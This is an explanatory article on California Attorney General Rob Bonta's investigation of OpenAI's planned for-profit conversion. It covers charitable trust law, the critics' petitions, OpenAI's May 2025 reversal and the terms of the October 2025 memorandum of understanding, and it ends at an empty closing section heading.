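# California Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of OpenAI's for-profit conversion

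## What power California had over OpenAI, and what it asked

OpenAI, the California company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Its founders set up a nonprofit corporation in Delaware, OpenAI, Inc., pledged its property to a public purpose and raised donations for it. The commercial business came later, under the nonprofit's control. When OpenAI planned to end that control, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, investigated whether assets pledged to charity would stay with charity. The investigation led to an agreement, signed on October 27, 2025, in which Bonta promised not to object to a revised plan that kept the nonprofit in charge. In November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, a separate matter.

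### The charity and the company under it

For its first few years, OpenAI was a research lab without products or revenue. OpenAI (2024) wrote that donors gave it $137 million in cash and cloud companies provided computing credits and discounts. The models its researchers wanted to train cost far more. In 2019, its leaders estimated that they would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

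So they created a for-profit company, put the nonprofit's board in charge of it, and offered investors and employees a capped share of the profits. The cap for the first investors was 100 times the money they put in. Anything the company earned beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to replace this arrangement. It wrote that investors were willing to back it but, at the scale of funding it now needed, wanted conventional shares. The for-profit would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, at a valuation set by independent financial advisors, and would hire staff for charitable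 work in fields such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI did not say explicitly that the nonprofit would lose control, as The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* noted at the time. But it is hard to see what else a plan for a PBC to run and control the business could mean. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, a press release from the Delaware Department of Justice (2025), also described the first proposal as one that would remove the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit's activities.

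### Why a California official can supervise a Delaware charity

A charity has no shareholders to complain if its directors give up something valuable for too little. State attorneys general instead act for the people the charity is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, according to its mission statement. California's claim to this role over OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, depends on several separate points, some much firmer than others.

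Under the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI's founders filed in December 2015, the nonprofit's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any private person. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, quotes the clause and lays out the California case law on such clauses. The state's courts have held since at least 1953 that a charity accepting assets takes them for the purposes declared in its charter, as though the donor had written the restriction into the gift. Here, "charitable trust" means that the law reserves the assets for a stated charitable purpose and the directors cannot divert them to a private one.

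Section 12598 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The section is part of the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which begins at section 12580.

The Act also covers charities formed in other states. Government Code section 12582.1 defines a charitable corporation to include "any similar foreign corporation doing business or holding property in this State". In American corporate law, "foreign" means formed elsewhere, so a Delaware company is foreign in California. OpenAI, Inc. meets this definition. It registered to do business in California in January 2016, joined the attorney general's registry of charitable trusts in 2017, has its headquarters in the state and gives a California address on its tax returns.

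Government Code section 12588 lets the attorney general investigate the transactions of a charity covered by the Act to learn whether it is carrying out the purposes in its charter. The office may require people to testify under oath and hand over records. Section 12591 lets the attorney general go to court, and it bars any court from modifying or ending a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case. OpenAI therefore could not have asked a California judge to loosen the restriction without including Bonta. The attorney general may also recover legal fees and experts' costs from defendants in enforcement actions, and may suspend the registration of a charity that breaks the Act.

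None of these sections requires a charity to get the attorney general's approval before a company it controls changes form. If Bonta thought the December plan would misuse charitable assets, he had to persuade either OpenAI or a judge. His practical power therefore lay in the threat of a lawsuit, and OpenAI could not easily wait for one to end. Its lawyers later told Bonta that its recent investments were conditional on near-term changes to its structure. An attorney general in that position can offer not to object if the company accepts certain conditions.

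### Where Delaware comes in

The contested part of California's claim is which state's law applies. The internal affairs doctrine says that the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's inner workings, such as its bylaws and board meetings. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* accepted that Delaware law covers these matters for OpenAI, Inc. But it relied on a 2012 California appeals decision, *Lidow v. Superior Court*, which recognized an exception where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. The petition argued that California had the stronger tie to the trust because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets while based and operating there.

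The division of authority between California and Delaware is clear enough in extreme cases. California doesn't set the quorum for OpenAI's board meetings, and Bonta would surely have had a case if a director had stolen the donations. The December plan was harder to classify because the charity's board would give up control of its subsidiary in exchange for shares. Whether it may do so is California's business as a question about charitable property, but looks much more like Delaware's as a question about whether directors met their duties to the corporation.

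OpenAI never pressed a challenge to Bonta's authority. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta dated May 15, 2025, its lawyers put the scope of his authority, the internal affairs doctrine and the choice between the two states' laws in a footnote, calling them matters "not profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general. They also did not concede that a charitable trust existed. They noted that a court was still considering whether early donations by Elon Musk, a co-founder then suing the company, had created an enforceable one. They argued that even if all the nonprofit's assets were in trust, those assets now consisted mainly of its stakes in the for-profit, which it had received at fair value in 2019.

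Five months later, OpenAI signed a rather different document, a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). The memorandum cites the Supervision Act and names the OpenAI nonprofit as an example of the out-of-state charities the Act covers. It also records that the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets in California. Under the memorandum, directors' duties follow Delaware law. This is close to the division the petitioners had proposed, but it settles little beyond this deal, because no court ruled on it and both sides reserved their rights in any other transaction or lawsuit.

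OpenAI may have left California's jurisdiction unchallenged because a win would have gained it little. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened her own review on October 9, 2024, after news of the planned conversion. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, her office retained independent counsel and a financial advisor, Moelis & Company, and coordinated with Bonta's office. Even if OpenAI had shown that only Delaware could object, it would still have faced Jennings, who wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the PBC.

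### What a full conversion can cost

Critics of OpenAI's plan repeatedly cited the case of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. State regulators at first approved the move without requiring any payment to charity, according to the health advocacy group Community Catalyst in *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). The Department of Corporations later decided that this had failed to protect the charity's assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million to a foundation. Gary Mendoza, the Commissioner of Corporations, rejected the offer, and the dispute took up nearly all of his three years in office, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*.

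The final payment was $3.2 billion, 32 times the opening offer, and went to two health foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The Markup describes the payment as stock, while Community Catalyst describes it as a mix of cash and equity in the new for-profit. Either way, most of the value came from Blue Cross's 80 percent stake in WellPoint. Regulators had required Blue Cross to devote that stake to charitable purposes, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996).

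The same reasoning, applied to OpenAI, produces very large sums. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that a for-profit taking over control should pay a premium for it to a charity wholly separate from OpenAI, and in October 2024 he put that premium at $30 billion or more. OpenAI's plan resembled the Blue Cross settlement in that the charity would have held shares in a business it no longer ran. The two differed in who represented the charity's interests. For Blue Cross, the regulator hired its own consultants to value the company and advise on how the new foundations should govern themselves, whereas OpenAI proposed to pay its existing nonprofit, whose board was itself designing the deal.

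Blue Cross is a weaker legal precedent than its fame suggests. It could not convert without the approval of Mendoza, who was not the attorney general, whereas OpenAI did not need equivalent approval from Bonta. In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the conversions of the 1990s depended on statutes that do not apply to OpenAI, citing a section of the Corporations Code on nonprofits that operate or control health facilities. An AI company is not a health facility, but the principle that wealth built up under a charitable charter must keep serving charity is part of the common law and much older than those statutes. Blue Cross is therefore more useful for judging what a full conversion can cost than what Bonta could have ordered on his own.

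### The letter of December 6, 2024

Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI would move control of its core business away from the nonprofit, and in November Bloomberg reported that the company was in talks with Bonta's office. The clearest public evidence of the investigation is a letter that deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin sent OpenAI on December 6, three weeks before the company published its plan. The Markup obtained the letter's main points. Lamerdin wrote that under OpenAI's articles of incorporation its assets "are irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", and that his office is responsible for protecting assets held in charitable trust. He asked OpenAI for its restructuring plan, the value of its assets, and how it meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit. He requested an answer by January 8, 2025.

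One would expect these questions from the law described above, because an attorney general cannot tell whether a charity is giving up too much without knowing what it is transferring and at what price. Lamerdin also wrote as though the trust's existence were beyond dispute, whereas OpenAI's lawyers referred five months later to a "purported" trust.

OpenAI published its plan on December 27, twelve days before the deadline. The post covered some of what the state had asked about. It described the new company and promised the nonprofit shares at a fair valuation, but gave no figure for the value of the nonprofit's interest. It is not known whether OpenAI sent Lamerdin anything more. When The Markup asked, a spokesperson for Bonta's office declined to comment on an ongoing investigation, "to protect its integrity". OpenAI would not answer questions on the record.

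### When the investigation began

The investigation began before Lamerdin's letter, since the office already described it as ongoing. On October 28, 2025, Bonta said in the press release *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated "over the last year and a half". That would put the start around April 2024, about five months before Reuters reported the plan and eight months before OpenAI announced it.

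An April 2024 start does not fit easily with Bonta's description of the investigation, which he said covered OpenAI's initial restructuring plan and then its revised one, because no plan was public at that time. He may have rounded up the investigation's length, or his office may have begun with a broader concern. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, then took him back after most of the staff threatened to quit, which raised doubts about whether the board really controlled the company. Public Citizen afterwards urged Bonta to investigate whether the nonprofit was acting under the effective control of its own subsidiary, and mentioned news reports that it might convert. An investigation prompted by such complaints could well have been under way when the restructuring plan arrived.

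*Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2025 deal, describes "nearly a year" of dialogue with the two attorneys general, which would put the first conversations in late 2024. That is compatible with a spring 2024 start to the investigation, since an office can study a charity for months before it talks to the charity's lawyers. Spring 2024 remains the best estimate, though it rests on one phrase of Bonta's.

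The investigative file is closed to the public, and Bonta has not disclosed what prompted the inquiry, whether his office used its power to compel records and sworn testimony, or whether it ever threatened to sue. His agreement with OpenAI relies on documents and information from the company, which may have supplied them voluntarily but could also have been compelled to. He was more open about his next investigation of OpenAI. Xinhua reported in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) that his office announced it had served a subpoena on September 30, 2026, weeks before it filed suit under consumer protection and public nuisance law.

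The memorandum's most important gap is that it contains no valuation of OpenAI's assets, though Lamerdin had asked what they were worth. In it, the Attorney General relied on a representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The memorandum also does not name the advisors who helped Bonta's office review the deal.

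## The critics' case, OpenAI's reply and the retreat of May 2025

OpenAI's critics made their case publicly, although Bonta's office kept its investigation private. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Bonta heard from a consumer group, two of OpenAI's competitors, about 60 California organizations, and a group of former OpenAI employees and academics. Most of them thought OpenAI was abandoning its charitable purpose, but some wanted Bonta to move the charity's wealth out of OpenAI's reach, while others wanted the charity to keep control of the company.

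### Paying out the charity

Public Citizen wrote to Bonta first, on January 9, 2024, seven weeks after Sam Altman's return as chief executive. Weissman, its president, suspected that the for-profit company now controlled the nonprofit. Directors who had reportedly voted to fire Altman were gone, and Microsoft, the main investor, had gained an observer's seat on the board. Weissman asked Bonta to investigate and, if he was right, to seek the nonprofit's dissolution, which California law allows when a charity fails to carry out its purposes. The nonprofit's assets would then endow foundations for AI ethics and safety.

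In *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*, Weissman added that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund that OpenAI managed. He wrote this second letter soon after Elon Musk first sued OpenAI, at the start of March 2024, and addressed it to both Bonta and Christopher Lamerdin, the deputy who sent OpenAI the state's questions that December. Lamerdin's name on the letter suggests that he was already handling the matter, which fits an investigation that began in spring 2024.

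By the autumn of 2024, Weissman had turned to what OpenAI would owe for converting. In Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, he noted that buyers usually pay 20 to 30 percent of a company's value for control of it. A new funding round reportedly valued OpenAI's for-profit at $150 billion, so he used the low end of that rule of thumb to estimate that control was worth $30 billion. He wanted an additional payment for lifting the profit caps.

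Weissman also proposed that OpenAI pay for an independent expert board, which would report to Bonta on how close the company was to AGI. If OpenAI reached AGI, he saw a strong case for handing the technology to the State of California. He admitted this was "unorthodox and complicated". Bonta had no obvious power to order it, though he could have asked for it as a condition of a deal.

Two of OpenAI's rivals also wanted Bonta's help. In a letter of December 12, 2024, Meta urged him to stop the conversion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Markup. Meta argued that startups would copy OpenAI and use a charity's tax advantages until they were ready to make money. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, asked for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused in April 2025. OpenAI's lawyers later quoted one reason from the refusal, that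 the Internal Revenue Service should decide questions about the nonprofit's tax exemption. That reason is enough to reject Musk's tax argument, but not his claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The office may also have been reluctant to let Musk sue for the state because he had just tried to buy the assets in question.

The petition of April 9, 2025 came from groups with less to gain. According to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led about 60 petitioners, a coalition known as EyesOnOpenAI. They wanted Bonta to sue and to halt the restructuring until OpenAI had accounted for every asset the charity had received or developed. They wanted the valuation to include the right to control the company and to be at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and other investors had offered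 for the charity's assets that February. Under their proposal, the assets would then go to charities fully independent of OpenAI.

In the *Petition for Attorney General Action*, the coalition accepted that OpenAI had acted legally in 2019 when it moved its staff and technology into the for-profit, because the nonprofit's board still controlled them. But it complained that this control had failed the only time it was really tested, when the board tried to fire Altman.

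The petitioners also relied on *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 decision in which a California appeals court refused to let a hospital charity spend its assets on medical clinics. The clinics might have done a lot of good, but the court held that a charity must serve its own stated purposes. The petitioners used the case to attack OpenAI's decision to drop a commitment to open-source technology from its charter. The case seems to fit the December plan better, because that plan would have turned a charity founded to make AGI benefit humanity into a general grantmaker.

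### Keeping the charity in control

Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, published an open letter to Bonta and Jennings later that April. More than 30 experts signed the letter, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

The critics thought no price would be enough, because a charity that gave up control of a leading AI company could never buy back as much influence over AGI. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

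OpenAI had justified its plan by citing investors' demand for ordinary shares. The signatories replied that this was a complaint about the capital structure, and that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying that structure required the charity to give up control. Within three weeks, OpenAI had separated the two issues by keeping nonprofit control but dropping the profit caps, which the signatories had also wanted to save.

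### What caused the reversal

OpenAI (2025) announced on May 5 that the nonprofit would continue to control the business. The for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and ordinary stock would replace the capped profit interests. *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) reported that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors. Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's chair, expected the two boards to have mostly the same members. Bonta's office called the investigation "an ongoing matter".

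Altman told employees that the decision followed talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, and Taylor gave the same explanation. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote in October that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. These accounts agree, but both sides had reasons to emphasize the attorneys general's role. OpenAI still needed both offices not to object, and elected officials like to take credit.

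The investors' deadline is better evidence. The news site PYMNTS reported that investors had made roughly $19 billion conditional on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. If OpenAI missed the deadline, some of the money would turn into debt and OpenAI could lose some of it. A lawsuit from either attorney general could have delayed the deal past that date.

The compromise also did little to threaten OpenAI's funding. Altman described it as good enough that investors were "happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. SoftBank had the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. Its finance chief said that from the company's perspective "nothing has really changed", the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025).

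Musk's lawsuit also gave OpenAI a reason to leave the nonprofit in control. About a week before the announcement, a federal judge dismissed some of his claims and let others go to trial in 2026. Keeping the nonprofit in control weakened his argument that OpenAI was abandoning its charity. It also gave OpenAI an answer to his $97.4 billion bid, because a nonprofit that keeps control does not have to set a price for that control.

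The bid may have prompted the idea. As Not For Private Gain later pointed out, the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover. So OpenAI was discussing a form of continued nonprofit control nearly three months before the reversal, for a reason other than charity law. But it was already talking to Bonta's office by then, and the voting rights could have helped with both the takeover threat and charity law.

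The attorneys general still look like the main cause of the retreat, because either could have gone to court before the investors' deadline, while Musk's trial would come after it. Bonta's own influence is much harder to estimate, since Jennings also wanted the nonprofit to keep control and neither office has published what it told OpenAI. The public record does not show whether Bonta demanded the change or the board had already chosen it when he raised the matter.

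### OpenAI's letter of May 15

Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition in a letter to Bonta. They argued that the petitioners were attacking a plan nobody intended to carry out. The nonprofit was not converting or giving up control, they said, so Bonta had nothing to halt and no lost control to value. They were right about the new plan but unfair to the petitioners, who, as Lovely observed, had accurately described the plan that was public when they wrote.

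On the charitable trust, OpenAI's lawyers denied that anyone had diverted assets to private use. They dismissed the petitioners' precedents, which involved telemarketers who raised money under false pretenses and a charity accused of giving its property to its own members for nothing. OpenAI's nonprofit had at least received a stake in the business in 2019. But the lawyers counted the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps among its charitable assets, and the new plan would exchange that right for shares in the PBC. Whether the exchange was fair depended on the number of shares, and the lawyers promised a "substantial" stake without giving a figure.

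The petitioners had also accused the nonprofit of breaking federal tax law by enriching private investors. They cited reports that Microsoft would take up to 75 percent of profits until it recovered its investment, and then 49 percent up to a cap of $92 billion, while the nonprofit got 2 percent. The lawyers replied that charities may pursue their missions through companies they control, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the maker of the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because Mozilla's foundation owns its company outright and has no outside shareholders to pay. But Bonta's office had already told Musk that tax exemption was a federal matter, so this argument was unlikely to succeed in California.

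The critics wanted the assets moved elsewhere because they distrusted the nonprofit's board, and the May 5 plan left that board in charge. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to five independent directors who had joined after the 2023 crisis, a stronger conflict of interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. They also rejected the suggestion that employees had backed Altman for the money. A former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting Altman told Lovely that this denial was a "blatant lie", because a share sale was under way and people had millions of dollars at stake. The former employee also described most of the board as Altman loyalists. This is one anonymous account, though Public Citizen had raised the share sale with Bonta in January 2024.

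OpenAI had also recruited some respectable allies. Its lawyers listed the members of a new commission that would advise the nonprofit on its charitable work. One was Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, which the Blue Cross settlement had helped fund. The Endowment's current president, Brenda Solorzano, had signed the petition.

### Whether a PBC must put its mission first

The most serious disagreement was over the PBC directors' duty to the mission. The old for-profit was a limited liability company whose operating agreement made its duty to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". A PBC's directors only have to weigh the mission alongside shareholders' profits and the interests of people the company affects.

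OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged this balancing duty. They replied that the nonprofit would keep the PBC faithful to the mission. The nonprofit alone would appoint the directors, it could remove them at any time and for any reason, and the PBC would need its consent for a sale or a change of mission. The commitment to grant the removal power was new. When Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again on May 12, press reports suggested that OpenAI had not decided whether to grant it.

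The campaign had already argued that the nonprofit's power to fire the PBC's directors would not be enough. If the directors conclude that their duty requires them to put profit first in some case, the nonprofit can replace them, but the new directors will owe the same duty and may decide the same way. The old board didn't have this problem, because it managed the company itself and did not have to weigh investors' profits against the mission.

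Enforcement would also be weaker. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a significant stake can sue a PBC for neglecting its public benefit. According to Not For Private Gain, no shareholder had enforced a public benefit in any reported case in the decade or so since Delaware created the form. The attorneys general could act against the nonprofit's board but would have no direct authority over the PBC's board.

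The campaign was right about the directors' duties and perhaps a little too pessimistic about enforcement. The nonprofit would be a large shareholder, so its board could sue, and Bonta or Jennings could press it to. But if the same people sat on both boards, as Taylor expected, the directors would have to sue themselves.

OpenAI could fix much of this by contract. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that directors owe their first duty to the mission, ahead of shareholders. It also called for either stronger management powers for the nonprofit or an independent body to enforce that duty.

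### The summer of 2025

Many critics thought the reversal settled less than the headlines suggested. Not For Private Gain compared the plans on six safeguards and assumed that Delaware's default rules would apply wherever OpenAI had made no public commitment.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable purpose comes before profit | Yes | No | No by default |
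| Attorneys general can enforce leaders' duty to that purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| Majority of the board is independent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing and assist a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

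Public Citizen still wanted to dissolve the nonprofit rather than repair the plan. Weissman argued that the nonprofit would behave like a corporate foundation that served the company's interests, while its special voting power protected the company's managers from their shareholders. Not For Private Gain wanted to strengthen that voting power as a protection for the public. Who is right depends mostly on whether the nonprofit's directors are willing to overrule management, and the events of 2023 gave both groups reason to doubt that they are.

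OpenAI treated much of this criticism as Musk's work. Its May 15 letter mentioned him nearly twenty times, by Lovely's count, and its lawyers wrote that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Orson Aguilar, the head of LatinoProsperity, complained that the company was now implying his coalition worked with Musk. Not For Private Gain told Lovely that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from Musk or any other competitor.

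OpenAI then used its court fight with Musk to subpoena several of its critics, including the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, an AI policy group whose staff had signed the Not For Private Gain letters. It sought information about their funding and any dealings with Musk. A defendant may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for a campaign against it. But these groups were also petitioning the officials who would decide whether to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, and answering a subpoena takes time and money for a small nonprofit.

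On September 5, 2025, Bonta and Jennings raised a concern of their own, writing to OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT for children and teenagers after reports of deaths that followed long conversations with the chatbot, including the suicide of a young Californian. Child safety was relevant, though unusual in a review of charitable assets, because OpenAI's charity exists to make sure that AI benefits people. The attorneys general could hardly judge whether a new structure would serve that purpose while ignoring harm from OpenAI's main product. The company now had to satisfy them about how it ran ChatGPT as well as who controlled the company. Later that month, Bonta called OpenAI's response encouraging, but he had not yet said whether he would oppose the restructuring.

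## What the October 2025 agreement requires

The agreement of October 27, 2025 is the California Attorney General's six-page *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In return for Bonta's promise not to object, OpenAI accepted conditions on who controls the PBC, how it makes safety decisions and what it tells the state. OpenAI completed the recapitalization, its switch to a PBC with ordinary shares, the next day. The terms are much better for the charity than those of the December 2024 plan, but many of OpenAI's promises have large exceptions, and Bonta would have to go to court to enforce any of the promises.

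### Control of the company

Under paragraph 2, only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. These powers come with Class N stock, which only the nonprofit holds and which is separate from its financial stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the nonprofit could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board.

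According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the PBC's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months without the nonprofit. If the nonprofit voted its 26 percent of the shares against a removal, about 90 percent of the other shares would have to be in favor. That would be hard to achieve, but it would get easier if OpenAI sold new shares and the nonprofit's percentage fell.

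Paragraph 7 gives the nonprofit a set of vetoes. The PBC needs its written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock, or create other stock that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the nonprofit as the holder of Class N stock.

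These vetoes protect the nonprofit's position but give it little say in the PBC's ordinary business. For example, the PBC can sign a computing contract or lobby a legislature without the nonprofit's approval.

The nonprofit keeps these powers only while it holds the Class N stock, and paragraph 2 lets its board decide whether to give the stock up. Giving it up would probably count as a change of control, which requires notice to Bonta but not his consent. He could still sue under paragraph 5, which requires the nonprofit's directors to further its mission. The board would have trouble defending a decision to give control away for nothing, but it would have a better case if it sold control for a very large sum. The agreement therefore does not permanently rule out something like the December 2024 plan.

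Paragraph 3 gives the PBC the same mission as the nonprofit, and paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter. In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and start helping it. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain noted that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it is not there.

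### Safety decisions

Paragraph 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against other interests as they usually must. Not For Private Gain had wanted the mission to come first in every decision. It welcomed this narrower rule but regretted that the rule did not cover other conflicts between profit and the mission, such as those over lobbying.

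Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, which remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. The PBC must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

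How much the committee can do depends on what counts as "safety and security", which the memorandum does not define. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would generate erotica. The directors must ignore the revenue this would bring in if it is a safety decision, but not if it is an ordinary product decision. The committee's contract with the PBC or the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority might settle such questions. Bonta is entitled to a copy of the contract, but neither document was public as of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Under paragraph 11, the nonprofit can also change the committee's authority if it gives Bonta advance notice.

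The nonprofit can still block an unsafe system through the committee, but it lost its separate claim to govern any AGI that OpenAI built. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had not extended to AGI, but Microsoft now keeps some commercial rights after AGI arrives, through 2032, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

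The promise on young people is the vaguest in the memorandum. Paragraph 12 commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". It sets no standard or deadline, so OpenAI could argue that whatever it was already doing was enough. The promise is surprisingly weak given that Bonta and Jennings, in their September 5 letter, had called the recent deaths "unacceptable" and promised to enforce safe deployment. On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in mental health crises, according to Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. Those changes may have reassured Bonta, but he did not make them a condition of the deal.

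### Independent directors

OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that nearly all the nonprofit's directors would also sit on the PBC's board, to "avoid fragmented governance". The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from the PBC's board but lets the chair attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. Any other director on the committee would, at first, also sit on the board of the company whose releases the committee might have to stop.

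Paragraph 14 gives OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. It calls for a "current" director, so OpenAI could comply by taking someone off the PBC's board, without recruiting anyone new. Paragraph 21 requires directors who stay on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties from the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. Employees and managers don't qualify, and the PBC's board itself decides whether any other director has a relationship that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI counted every director except Altman as independent. Lovely was more doubtful, because a watchdog project had reported that Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could benefit from its commercial activity. If those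 three don't count, only four of the PBC's eight directors at the time of the deal were independent, one short of a majority.

Paragraph 13 is more favorable to the nonprofit. The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. This could give the Safety and Security Committee a proper staff if the board asks for one.

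### What the state can see

| Paragraph | What OpenAI must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Publish a report at least once a year on the PBC's progress toward the mission | No specific measures or data to report |
| 18 | Make senior PBC staff available to Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year | No duty to publish anything about the meetings |
| 19 | Give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in Class N rights or a headquarters move out of California | Bonta has no veto |
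| 20 | Pay for experts to help Bonta review those transactions | Covers only reasonable costs, and the nonprofit pays them rather than the PBC |

A notice that leaves out material facts doesn't start the 21-day period. Three weeks is probably long enough for Bonta to ask a judge to halt a transaction, but it is very little time to work out whether the charity is getting a fair price, given that his office took about a year and a half to review the restructuring.

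### The promise to stay in California

In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. Its unnamed sources called this a "last-ditch" option, according to SFist (2025). OpenAI risked losing $19 billion that investors had tied to the restructuring. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company was considering a move, although The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported a weaker denial, that there were no concrete plans.

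Altman called Bonta about two weeks before the deal. He said OpenAI wanted to stay in California and would neither leave nor sue the state if Bonta blocked the restructuring, according to the Journal's later report, as summarized by Asianet Newsable. Altman also wrote publicly that he had told Bonta OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued". The Journal reported that Bonta had been prepared to file a lawsuit, which suggests that the threat of legal action was real.

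It is unclear how much the talk of leaving California mattered. Bonta would still have had authority over OpenAI after a move, as long as it kept doing business in the state. But California would have lost jobs and tax revenue, and Bonta is an elected official. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had called him to emphasize that OpenAI was still in the city. The memorandum's opening pages describe OpenAI's thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, though these benefits have little to do with whether a charity is protecting its assets.

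Paragraph 1 requires the nonprofit and the PBC to keep their headquarters in California, subject to the nonprofit's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors decided that those duties required a move, paragraph 19 would oblige the nonprofit only to give Bonta 21 days' notice. Bonta therefore overstated the result when he announced it as "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". Altman's assurances on the phone add nothing legally, because paragraph 25 excludes any oral understandings.

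### How binding the agreement is

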